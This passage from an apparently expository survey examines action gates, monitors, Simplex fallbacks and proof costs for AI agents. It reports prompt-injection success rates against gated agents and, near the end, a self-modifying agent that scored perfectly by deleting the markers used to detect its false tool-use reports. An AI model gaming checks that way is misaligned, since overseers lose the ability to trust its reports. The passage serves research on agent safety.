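This is because a monitor has no information about a run's future steps. If a run would break the policy by ending now, the monitor has to halt it immediately, even if a later step could repair it. The monitor must also reject any bad run after a finite number of steps. Every policy it can enforce therefore fits the definition.

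"Never refund more than the customer paid" is a safety property, because an excessive refund violates it immediately. "Eventually refund every returned laptop" isn't, because the shop could always pay later. "Refund every returned laptop within 14 days" is a safety property, but a gate can't enforce it, because the deadline passes even if the gate halts the agent. Schneider used a similar example to show that monitors can't enforce every safety property. For the same reason, AgenticRei could only raise an alarm when an agent missed a deadline.

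Rules about information flow cause a different problem. Whether an email reveals something about the inbox depends on what the agent would have written if the inbox had been different, and a monitor can't observe that from a single run. It has to enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on sending anything after reading the inbox, which also blocks harmless messages. Meijer's verifier avoids this problem because it analyses the whole plan, and therefore every possible run, before execution.

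*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress single actions or insert new ones. It requires a monitor to be sound, so that everything it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent, so that it doesn't change the meaning of runs that already obey. A monitor that blocks everything is sound but not transparent.

An edit automaton, which can suppress and insert actions, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The monitor holds the payment until the agent sends the confirmation, then releases both. But an agent often needs the result of one tool call before it can choose the next, so it may never send the confirmation while the payment is on hold.

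Ray therefore analyses a gate that has to decide on each action before it runs and can't undo it afterwards. If the gate always has the correct facts and the policy allows at least one run, the gate can soundly and transparently enforce the policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is enough to distinguish allowed histories from forbidden ones. The payment rule doesn't qualify, because the confirmation may never come if the gate allows the payment, and blocking the payment may interfere with a run that would have obeyed the rule. Allowing the gate to substitute a safer action doesn't enlarge the set of policies it can enforce.

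The check can enforce spending caps and withdrawn permissions, but policies become hard to analyse if their counters can go down as well as up. If a policy has two such counters and can test them for zero, no program can always work out whether it would ever block anything. Ray describes a restricted language in which totals only rise and are compared only with fixed limits, and a program can always answer this question for policies written in it.

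The gate may be wrong about the facts, and its refusals affect what the agent does next. Ray tested gates that used small language models to judge each call. Over 949 runs, the stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls and lowered task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. Across 389 tasks compared with and without this gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. A gate's error rate on recorded actions therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it works in use.

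### Four gates for an airline

Gates can also help an agent do its job. *Reason Less, Verify More*, a workshop paper from August 2026, tested this on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves customers simulated by another model. The agent is given a written policy, but the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. For GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, 78% of the observed failures left the wrong data in the database without producing an error message.

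The experimenters added four short programs that read the database and checked each proposed change before it ran. In a separate audit, they counted a block as correct if the benchmark's solution did not include the blocked action.

| What the gate blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|
| Cancellations that don't qualify under the fare, timing, insurance and flight rules | 161 of 161 |
| Changes to records the agent hasn't read in the session | 70 of 90 |
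| Baggage changes that break the allowance or pricing rules | 2 of 42 |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 of 9 |

Across 50 tasks with five attempts each, the four gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed on all five attempts also rose, from 8% to 26%. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them, because the cancellation gate checks the database rather than the customer's claims.

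In the first test, 25 of the 31 extra successes came from tasks in which a gate blocked something, and the cancellation gate produced most of the gain. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, so a simple, deterministic rule can still be a bad one. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the experimenters ran that test only once, and the true gain could be close to zero.

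The gates didn't help in every case. In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same refusal and never found an allowed solution. GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks in which gates blocked its actions. In the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden changes, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. That drop could be chance, though a bug in the gates also blocked some valid retries. Another benchmark tested a gate that checked for badly formed calls, but there were no such calls to block in 200 tasks.

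The experimenters tested the gates on the same tasks throughout, so the results may not carry over to new tasks. The refusal messages may also account for some of the gain, since the agent learned from them what it had done wrong. The study is good evidence for checking actions before they run, but the agent didn't have to justify its actions, so the study doesn't test whether demanding a proof from it would work better.

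### A proof about the framework itself

The ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions, called an agent framework, can have bugs of its own. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved that, whatever the model does, a small framework called PocketFlow lets it read files only inside one chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

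Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of the permitted type, so the result must hold for every such action. They first show that a simple, abstract machine obeys the three rules for every sequence of actions. They then show that the abstract machine can match each step of a more detailed model of PocketFlow, so by induction every run of the detailed model obeys the rules too. Dafny then translates the verified program into Python, the language it runs in.

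The guarantee holds regardless of the model's abilities or intentions, as long as every outside effect passes through the verified software. The proof assumes this condition, called complete mediation, and doesn't establish it. Because the proof doesn't cover a direct network connection or a flaw in the operating system, Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework in a sandbox as well.

The three rules also add little protection when a framework gives the agent a general command line, because that one tool can do almost anything. If the shop put its refund tool on the approved list, the rules would allow a refund of any size. To limit the amount, the shop would have to add a rule about it and prove that the framework enforces that rule too.

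## What the system does when no proof arrives

PocketFlow stops its agent after a fixed number of steps, even in the middle of a task. This is fine for an agent that reads files, because stopping partway does no harm. But a surgical robot with the same limit might stop just after making an incision. "No proof, no action" carries the same risk, because waiting for a proof is safe only if nothing harmful happens in the meantime.

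If a gate holds up an email, the recipient probably reads it a few hours late. If it holds up every command to a moving car, including the command to brake, the car keeps going. If it holds up a heart drug, the patient may get worse. And if a contract expires at midnight, a proof that arrives the next morning comes too late.

Hospitals have had this problem with ordinary software. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes "hard stops", which prevent clinicians from placing a dangerous order, sometimes until they consult an expert such as a pharmacist. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an alert that was almost a hard stop and caused clinically important delays to treatment.

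### Duties to act

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov stated the difficulty in 1942 in his First Law, which forbids a robot to harm people "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". Bringsjord and colleagues sketch a formal version in which, if some state of affairs would injure a human, every robot ought to see to it that this state does not come about. The formula does not distinguish between causing an injury and failing to prevent one.

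R2, the hospital robot, has a patient who needs a painkiller, and *a* is the action of giving the drug. If R2 can prove Must(*a*), it can also prove May(*a*), because every required action is permitted, and the gate releases the drug. The conflict arises when the duty exists but R2 can't prove it, perhaps because the server that holds the patient's allergy record is down. The gate then blocks the drug, and R2 breaches its duty by waiting.

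Requiring a proof for waiting as well would not help. If Must(*a*) is true, May(not *a*) is false, so R2 can't soundly prove that it may wait. If it can't prove that it may act either, it will still end up doing one or the other. Any rule of this kind therefore has to allow one option without proof, and "no proof, no action" allows waiting. That is a good choice for a bank transfer but may be a bad one when a patient is in extreme pain and unlikely to be allergic.

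Bringsjord and colleagues propose consulting people whenever the software reaches no verdict. That may not help R2's patient either, because a long consultation also delays the painkiller.

### Possible responses

A system that lacks a proof has more options than standing still, but each option needs something that may be missing.

| Response | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and explain | The shop's agent tells the customer that the warehouse scan is missing | A situation that stays safe while nothing happens |
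| Gather more evidence | The agent asks the warehouse to scan the laptop | Time, and a source that can still answer |
| Take a smaller or reversible step | The agent issues store credit that the shop can cancel | A step that the existing evidence justifies |
| Hand over to a person | A manager decides on the refund | Someone who can answer before the harm occurs |
| Switch to a prepared fallback | A driverless car brakes and pulls over | A fallback that is safe from the current state |

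A refusal is more useful if it tells the agent what would succeed. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a system that let sales staff query a company's database in ordinary language. A language model helped work out the question, but only a fixed program could turn it into a database query. That program recognised a few thousand question templates and declined everything else. When it declined a question, the system offered the nearest ones it could answer. Wu calls this structural abstention, because the system refuses requests it cannot express. Under statistical abstention, a system produces an answer but withholds it if its estimated confidence is too low. Like Wu's system, a gate that requires proof needs no confidence estimate. It could also tell the agent which certificate is missing, or what size of refund would pass.

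Wu recommends the design only where users act on answers without checking them, the same kinds of question keep coming up, and a wrong answer is worse than a refusal. The last condition fails for the car and the patient. Wu suggests extending the idea from answers to actions but has not built such a system.

Smaller steps suit machines that can run at partial capacity. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a diagnosis agent in a safety-critical setting. If data are missing or contradictory, a supervisor program blocks any physical action, gives a short explanation and alerts a person. Its other conservative defaults are to keep monitoring the equipment or run it at reduced power.

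Handing decisions over to a person can fail when many systems need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from the company before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests piled up, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reported that cars stopped where they were or pulled over, some blocking intersections, and that Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening.

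Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a power cut raises the number received to 30, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 20 minutes to reach the front. This can happen even if the staff are excellent and their answers correct, because the system was designed for requests that arrive independently, and a power cut makes many cars send them at once.

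Some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked others, so clearing the streets could require moving them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That is difficult for a system that treats each car separately. Even if stopping is safe for one car, it may not be safe when fifty cars do it. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo planned a software update to let its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". The update may mean fewer requests for confirmation, which would be an improvement only if the cars handle dark intersections well without that confirmation.

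A fallback prepared in advance can work without anyone having to respond. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) uses language models to plan how to restore electricity after an outage, when doing nothing leaves people without power. If the model that chooses between plans gives no answer or an invalid one, an ordinary program picks the plan with the best score. The score rises with restored supply, especially to critical users, and falls with voltage violations and overloaded lines. The chosen action must still pass a separate check of whether the network can carry the power, which matters because enough restored supply could outweigh a violation in the score.

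### Stopping after an investigation

Agents often give up before looking for the evidence. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Evidence to Action* with a benchmark called SafeActBench. They call it "investigated non-action" when an agent stops only after finding out why the action should not go ahead.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a charge that they wrongly say is a duplicate. One agent refuses immediately. Another looks up the charge, sees that it isn't a duplicate, and then refuses. Neither pays any money, but the first agent can't explain its decision and would probably also have refused a customer with a real duplicate.

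The benchmark has 656 invented cases in six fields, including healthcare, finance and smart homes. The agent sees the task and its tools, but not the list of facts it has to establish. A program with no AI judge then replays each run and checks whether the agent established every required fact about the right item before acting. Reading that one charge is $49.99, for example, doesn't establish the amount of another.

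Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two kinds of agent software. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among these ten combinations.

| Task | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action | 86 | 77.9–97.7% |
| Investigate, then take no action | 175 | 34.3–72.6% |
| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 31.3–61.1% |
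| Take several actions in a chain | 132 | 12.1–65.2% |
| Take several actions with branching dependencies | 132 | 34.1–65.9% |

The agents were good at judging an action that someone else had set out, but much worse when they had to collect the evidence themselves. In the cases that called for no action, they stopped before completing the required investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs. These early stops made up more than half of the failures in every combination, and more than three-quarters in eight of the ten. A gate would not detect any of them, because an agent that gives up requests nothing. An organisation that looks only at its gate's log could mistake an agent that gives up too easily for a careful one.

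Agents also made the opposite mistake of acting before the evidence was complete. In the single-action cases, this happened in between 37.0% and 66.9% of the runs in which the agent tried to act. When agents had all the evidence, they carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations and 83.3% of the time in the other. A gate that blocked early attempts and identified the missing fact might therefore help a great deal, though the benchmark did not test one. The scores also depend on the designers' list of required facts for each case, so an agent that stopped for a good reason but skipped an item on the list would fail.

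### A control step with a reserve

Sometimes there is no time to gather more evidence. Proof-Carrying Contracts, by Ciliberto and colleagues, handles these cases with an automatic control step that needs nothing from the agent. The step reads the current state and waits if waiting until its next run cannot break the contract. If waiting is too risky, it makes a prepared correction. If no correction is available, it closes the contract by the agreed procedure.

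There may be no time to search for a proof at that point, so the designers must prove before the contract starts that, from every state that satisfies the constraint, whatever the control step chooses will keep it satisfied. The tests the control step uses to choose must also be simple enough that a program can always decide them.

Take again the agent that runs jobs on rented computers with a budget of 100 euros. Suppose that the jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute and that shutting them down can take 5 minutes. Stopping the jobs could then cost 10 euros, and the contract has to keep that money in reserve. With *b* for the bill, *r* for the highest rate of charging, *h* for the time a shutdown may still need and *B* for the budget, the constraint is:

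*b* + *rh* ≤ *B*

Suppose the control step waits 3 minutes at a time. If the bill is 84 euros, it could reach 90 during the wait, which would leave exactly enough for a shutdown. If the bill is 85 euros, it could reach 91, which would leave too little, so the control step stops the jobs at once. During the shutdown, the bill rises by at most 2 euros a minute, while the reserve still needed falls by 2 euros a minute. A shutdown that starts at 85 euros therefore ends with a bill of at most 95 euros.

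The agent can't spend the reserve. If the bill is 82 euros and the agent asks to double the number of jobs, the rate rises to 4 euros a minute and the reserve to 20 euros. The bill and reserve then total 102 euros, which is over the 100-euro limit, so the agent can't prove that the request is safe. If the contract required only that the bill itself stay below 100 euros, the agent could run it up to 99, and no fallback could then keep it below 100.

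The contract reserves time in the same way, so the control step can finish closing it before the deadline. But closing a contract may not undo what the agent has done. If the travel contract expires after the agent has booked only two nights, the family still has those bookings, which it may not want.

### Simplex and shields

Control engineers have long used a similar arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, for aircraft and other machines. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a backup safety controller, and a monitor that switches to the backup when danger is imminent. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground, the safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. It can't fly the mission, but a safety controller only has to maintain or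 restore safety, not match the main controller's abilities, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

The switch has to happen while the safety controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the safety controller can also keep the system within those limits from then on. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer recoverable. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must brake as soon as a check finds the wall less than 42 metres away,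 or earlier if the car may be speeding up.

All this depends on the safety controller and the switching program running in every cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses. An operating system fault that crashes either one leaves the machine unprotected. A payment gate can be designed to block every payment if it crashes, but a car can keep moving after its brake controller crashes.

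Verifying the safety controller in advance can be hard, particularly if it is also a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace that verification. In a case study of groups of F-16s, the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture still provably prevented collisions.

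Shields do a similar job for controllers that learn by trial and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes one form, in which the shield removes the unsafe actions at every step and the learner picks from the rest. In another form, the learner picks first and the shield replaces an unsafe choice. Unlike a default-deny gate, which can reject every request, a shield must always allow at least one action.

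It can do this only from what *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls winning states, from which some strategy is certain to stay safe. Combining shields is also risky, because they may have no permitted action in common. For example, a shield that monitors the road ahead might allow a car only to brake, while one that monitors a truck close behind allows it only to keep its speed. The same can happen to an agent that has to satisfy two departments' policies.

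When the observations don't determine the system's state, the shield has to account for every state that fits them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) develops shielding for this case and notes that a shield can't force the controller to reach its goal. For example, a delivery robot could circle a car park forever without breaking a safety rule.

### A safe way out of every state

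The control step, Simplex and shields all rely on one condition. Let *R* be a set of safe states and *F* the set of verified fallback actions. Then:

∀*s* ∈ *R* ∃*f* ∈ *F*: ∃*t* Model(*f*, *s*, *t*) ∧ ∀*t* (Model(*f*, *s*, *t*) → *t* ∈ *R*)

From every state in *R*, at least one verified action must be possible, and it must lead only to states in *R*. The system must also start in *R*, and the gate must refuse any action that could take the system outside *R*. A safe action then remains available however often the agent fails to find a proof.

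For an agent that writes emails, waiting is usually a safe fallback from every state, so plain default-deny is enough. Where waiting isn't always safe, the condition adds to what the agent must prove before it begins. A surgical robot would have to show before the first incision that it could close the wound even if it found no further proof. For R2's patient, waiting and giving the full dose may both be unsafe, so the hospital has to arrange a safe fallback in advance, such as a small dose that a doctor has already approved for that patient or a nurse who can come within minutes.

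*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) says that how to adapt Simplex to agents that run on language models remains an open question, because these agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than broken hardware or plain logic errors. That difference should matter less than it seems, because Simplex doesn't depend on why the main controller fails. Designing the fallback looks harder. A car can reasonably brake in response to many problems, but an agent halfway through moving a company's payroll to a new bank has no equivalent action, so someone has to design a safe stopping point for each kind of task.

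### Harm by withholding evidence

A gate that blocks actions without proof gives a veto to anyone who controls the evidence. A warehouse can block a refund by never scanning the returned laptop. Checking signatures doesn't help, because nobody has forged anything, and a certificate that someone is withholding looks the same as one that is late. Racioppi's gate also blocks actions when its list of withdrawn mandates is too old, so anyone who could stop that list from updating could halt every agent that depends on it.

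Sometimes the person who withholds the evidence also profits. In the travel contract, the agency earns its fee only if the consulate grants the visa. If the family changed its mind about the trip and missed a visa appointment, the contract would expire and the family would get the 300-euro fee back, even if the agent had done all its work.

Without a gate, agents can act even when evidence is missing. Lin and colleagues took 43 of their single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable to three of the ten combinations. The agents acted less often, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the affected tool at some point. When the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases. A gate that required the record would have blocked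 the action every time, which would help an attacker who wanted to prevent a necessary action.

Designers can weaken the veto by accepting any of several independent sources for a fact, and by making sure that whoever can delay the evidence doesn't gain from the delay. The fallback should also need as little outside evidence as possible, since an attacker who can cut off the evidence for an action may be able to do the same to the fallback. A car that can brake using only its own sensors is safer in this respect than one that has to contact a control centre first.

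Accepting weaker evidence after a delay stops the warehouse from blocking a refund indefinitely, but it is riskier because a dishonest customer can gain by keeping the stronger evidence from arriving. The weaker evidence should therefore justify only a smaller or reversible action. For instance, after five days without a warehouse scan, a courier's receipt could be enough for store credit that the shop can cancel, but not for a $2,500 payment.

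## The cost of finding proofs

A refund can stall even when the laptop has been returned, the payment is safe, and nobody is withholding evidence. The agent may not find a proof in time, or the search may cost more than the refund is worth.

When a gate requires proofs, someone has to write the specification, the agent has to find the proofs, the gate has to check them, and people have to wait. The gate also blocks some safe actions because the agent can't find a proof. Writing the specification is mostly one-off work. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) needed 583 lines of Lean for 45 rules, which covered 43 tools for shop, airline and telecom agents. Software drafted the rules from written policies, and people corrected them. Proofs about real programs need far more groundwork. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) relied on about 26,000 lines of trusted definitions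 to verify code from the messaging app Signal.

A specification can pay back part of its cost by making the search easier. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can fix real bugs and prove the fixes correct. Claude Opus 4.8 used 389,000 input tokens per solved bug when it had a specification and 517,000 when it didn't. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers price a model's work.)

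### Searching and checking

A program checks a proof by testing whether each step follows from earlier ones, so a proof of 20 steps needs 20 small tests. An agent that has to find the same proof must choose each step. If it has ten options each time, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Real provers discard most options early, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every statement. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this with the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

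Finding a proof can take far more work than checking it. A team of agents run by the AI company Anthropic took almost two weeks and produced about six billion tokens to write a proof of Fermat's last theorem in Lean, even though they could follow the route that Andrew Wiles had found in the 1990s. Lean then checked the finished proof, which is the only part a gate has to do.

Checking can still take too long for some uses. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) proves properties of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. One 3,124-byte program needed 15,221 lines of Lean, and the slowest file took 139 seconds to process on a 10-core desktop processor. That is acceptable for a program that is checked once and used for years, but not for a refund while the customer waits on the phone. A gate should also limit the size of the proofs it accepts, or an agent could tie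 it up with enormous ones.

### Safe actions without a proof

When the search for a proof fails, the gate blocks the action even if the action is safe. Often the search fails because the agent has run out of time or money, and the failed search still has to be paid for. In *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026), one model wrote 407,025 tokens over 100 attempts and another wrote 307,349, and neither produced a valid proof. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) describes an agent that uses its failed attempts to decide whether to continue or start again with a different approach, which cut computing costs by an average of 28.2% on a set of university competition problems.

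More computing time doesn't always help an agent find a proof. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every statement, whether a proof exists. So an agent that has searched for an hour may have no way of knowing whether it would find a proof in another minute or no proof exists. For example, the agent might want to run a script that emails customer records to a stranger if a certain calculation ever finishes. The script is safe if the calculation runs forever, but Turing's result means that no general method can determine whether it does for every such script.

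These limits rarely affect a spending cap. Statements such as 900 + 600 ≤ 2,000 belong to a part of arithmetic that programs can always decide. A designer who uses only simple rules can also avoid the search altogether, as AgenticRei does with lookups that take less than a millisecond.

A false block can also come from missing information. In the travel contract, an agent that can't see the total already committed can't justify even a one-euro booking. The booking may be harmless, but the statement to be proved covers every possible total. That statement is false, so no prover can prove it, and the fix is to let the agent see the total.

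### When a gate pays for itself

Whether these costs are justified depends on the harm the gate prevents. Let *p* be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, *L* the loss from one of them, *B* the benefit of a safe action, *q* the share of safe actions left unproved, and *c* the proof cost per action.

Without a gate, the average action is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. With a gate that stops every harmful action, it is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*B* − *c*. The gate pays if the second amount is larger, which simplifies to:

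*pL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*qB*

The left side is the loss prevented. The right side is the cost of the proof plus the benefit lost through false blocks.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, a proof costs 50 cents, a tenth of safe actions go unproved, and a safe action is worth 20 dollars. The right side is 0.50 + 0.999 × 0.1 × 20, or about 2.50 dollars per action. If a harmful action costs 50,000 dollars, the gate prevents an average loss of 50 dollars per action and pays for itself 20 times over. At 500 dollars, it prevents an average loss of only 50 cents and isn't worth having. The gate breaks even when a harmful action costs 2,498 dollars, so it makes sense to sort actions by risk before demanding proofs.

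False blocks account for $2 of the $2.50, so making proofs free would lower the break-even loss only to $1,998. Halving the share of false blocks would lower it to $1,499.

No gate stops every harmful action. If a share *s* of them slips through, the condition becomes:

*p*(1 − *s*)*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*qB*

If each harmful action would cause a loss of 50,000 dollars, the gate breaks even by catching one in 20 of them, but if the loss is 3,000 dollars, it has to catch about five in six.

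The 50 cents doesn't include the cost of writing the specification. If the specification costs 50,000 dollars and the gate handles a million actions, it adds 5 cents to each. If the gate handles only 1,000 actions, it adds 50 dollars to each, and the gate then costs more than it saves even when a harmful action costs 50,000 dollars.

*B* measures the difference between acting and not acting, so it has to include any harm that a refusal causes. For R2's patient, who is in extreme pain, a hospital might value a timely dose at 5,000 dollars. With the other figures unchanged, the gate would be worth using only if a harmful dose cost more than 500,000 dollars.

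The comparison also changes if a cheaper control is available. Suppose an ordinary policy engine costs almost nothing, blocks no safe actions and stops 90% of harmful ones. Adding a proof requirement can then prevent only the remaining 10% of the harm, so the break-even loss rises to about 25,000 dollars.

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) makes a similar comparison for software. For most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, partly because users rather than developers bear the cost of the bugs. A company that counts only its own losses will likewise set *L* too low and reject a gate that would have protected its customers.

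The hardest number to estimate is probably *p*, because attackers can change it. If they found a way to raise the share of harmful actions from 0.1% to 1%, the gate would save money even if each harmful action cost only 500 dollars. Averages are also a poor guide to a loss that would bankrupt the company, because a bankrupt company can't collect the savings on later actions.

### What proofs cost in 2026

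The price of finding a proof varies enormously with the difficulty of the statement. *VERITAS* (2026) reports a proof search that costs less than one cent per theorem, including failed attempts, on a benchmark of 244 theorems. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) collects prices for harder mathematics. The table uses these prices in the worked example instead of the 50 cents.

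| Prover | Task | Average cost per problem | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VERITAS* | Benchmark theorems | Under $0.01 | About $2,000 |
| AxProverBase | Problems from several benchmarks | $12.60 | About $14,600 |
| Aleph | University competition problems | $68 | About $70,000 |
| Archon | Research-level mathematics | $975 | About $977,000 |

Most statements about refunds are much easier than competition problems, so the top row is probably the best guide to them. Proofs about programs can be expensive. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) allows its provers up to 30 dollars and 5 hours for a single function, though these are limits rather than typical amounts.

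The cost also depends on the agent. In *Djinnlang* (2026), a person writes a specification and an AI agent writes the program and proves it correct. For the same three programs, the agent Codex took 33 minutes and cost an estimated 47 dollars, while Claude Code took 21 hours and cost 1,026 dollars, including 666 dollars spent making the programs faster. An organisation therefore can't work out *c* from the specification alone.

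Nobody seems to have published measurements of the time or computation an agent needs to find a proof for each tool call. The nearest measurements come from Sankar and colleagues, whose gate, LeanGuard, avoids that search. They proved in advance that the program that applies the policy always gives the answer the policy's formal meaning requires, so for each call the program only has to evaluate the rules.

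They also built a search that looks for a permitted alternative when the gate refuses a call. If an account has spent 60 of its 100-unit budget and the agent asks to spend 70, the search can suggest 40 and prove that the policy allows it. In a test on 252 recorded calls that had been refused because of a wrong value, it found a permitted alternative for 88. Finding one took a median of 2 milliseconds, so proofs for simple rules can take almost no time to find.

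The gate's larger drawback was that models completed fewer tasks. Without the gate, five fairly small Qwen models completed 72.7% of the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench and made at least 33 forbidden calls. With it, they made no forbidden calls but completed 68.9% of the tasks. When the gate also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the 72.7% without a gate.

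On a second benchmark, which includes attacks, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut the completion rate for harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The policy probably caused most of this loss, because under it the agents could read records but not change anything. In telecom, where the harmless tasks required no changes, the completion rate stayed the same. A faster prover would not have helped with the other tasks.

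### From one kernel to 123 libraries

Until recently, most of the cost of software proofs was human labour. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Kleppmann reports that proving its 8,700 lines of C correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof by 2009. That is half a day's work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs, which is about 900 times the length of seL4's.

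The two projects proved different things. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the new proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed arbitrary data to the libraries. Each proof shows that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A library could still return wrong answers, and the proofs don't cover code that the test programs never reach. The seL4 proof is much stronger because it shows that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, but it covers much less code.

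*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* estimates what seL4's proof would cost with AI. It divides the work into 70,000 to 140,000 statements and prices each at AxProverBase's 12.60 dollars, for a total of 0.9 to 1.8 million dollars. If the original 20 person-years cost 3 million dollars, AI would save 40% to 70%. But at one cent per statement, the total would be at most 1,400 dollars. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how hard the statements are, and prices from mathematics benchmarks are weak evidence of that.

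The work of proving a fact about a software library is spread over every later run until the library changes, whereas a proof about one tool call is used only once. It therefore makes sense to prove general facts about a payment tool in advance and leave only some arithmetic for each payment.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the same rule to self-modification in 2003. His Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with a program for solving problems, another that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and the reward it should maximise.

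The machine searches for a proof that switching to some new code now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. When it finds one, it switches. The new code may replace any part of the machine, including the search program. Because the machine compares each change with continuing to search, it should reject a small gain that would prevent a larger one later. Schmidhuber therefore called each change globally optimal, given the axioms.

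Schmidhuber accepted that even with unlimited computing time, the machine would have to ignore any improvement whose benefit it couldn't prove. This requirement would exclude nearly every useful change to today's AI agents. Whether a new set of instructions makes a language model a better programmer depends on the model and the tasks, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer. In the break-even condition, *q* would be close to 1.

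### Tests and statistical bounds

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the self-rewriting but replaces the proof with tests. An agent based on a language model edits its own code, and the system tries the new version on programming tasks. The system archives versions that still work and picks the parents of later versions from that archive. The best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another benchmark. Testing was expensive too, at about $22,000 for one run on SWE-bench.

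An agent can pass a test without making the improvement the test is meant to detect. In one experiment, researchers wanted versions of an agent that would stop falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports.

Later systems use test results more carefully. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), from a group that includes Schmidhuber, chooses which agents to develop further by how well their descendants have done. The group had observed that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be.

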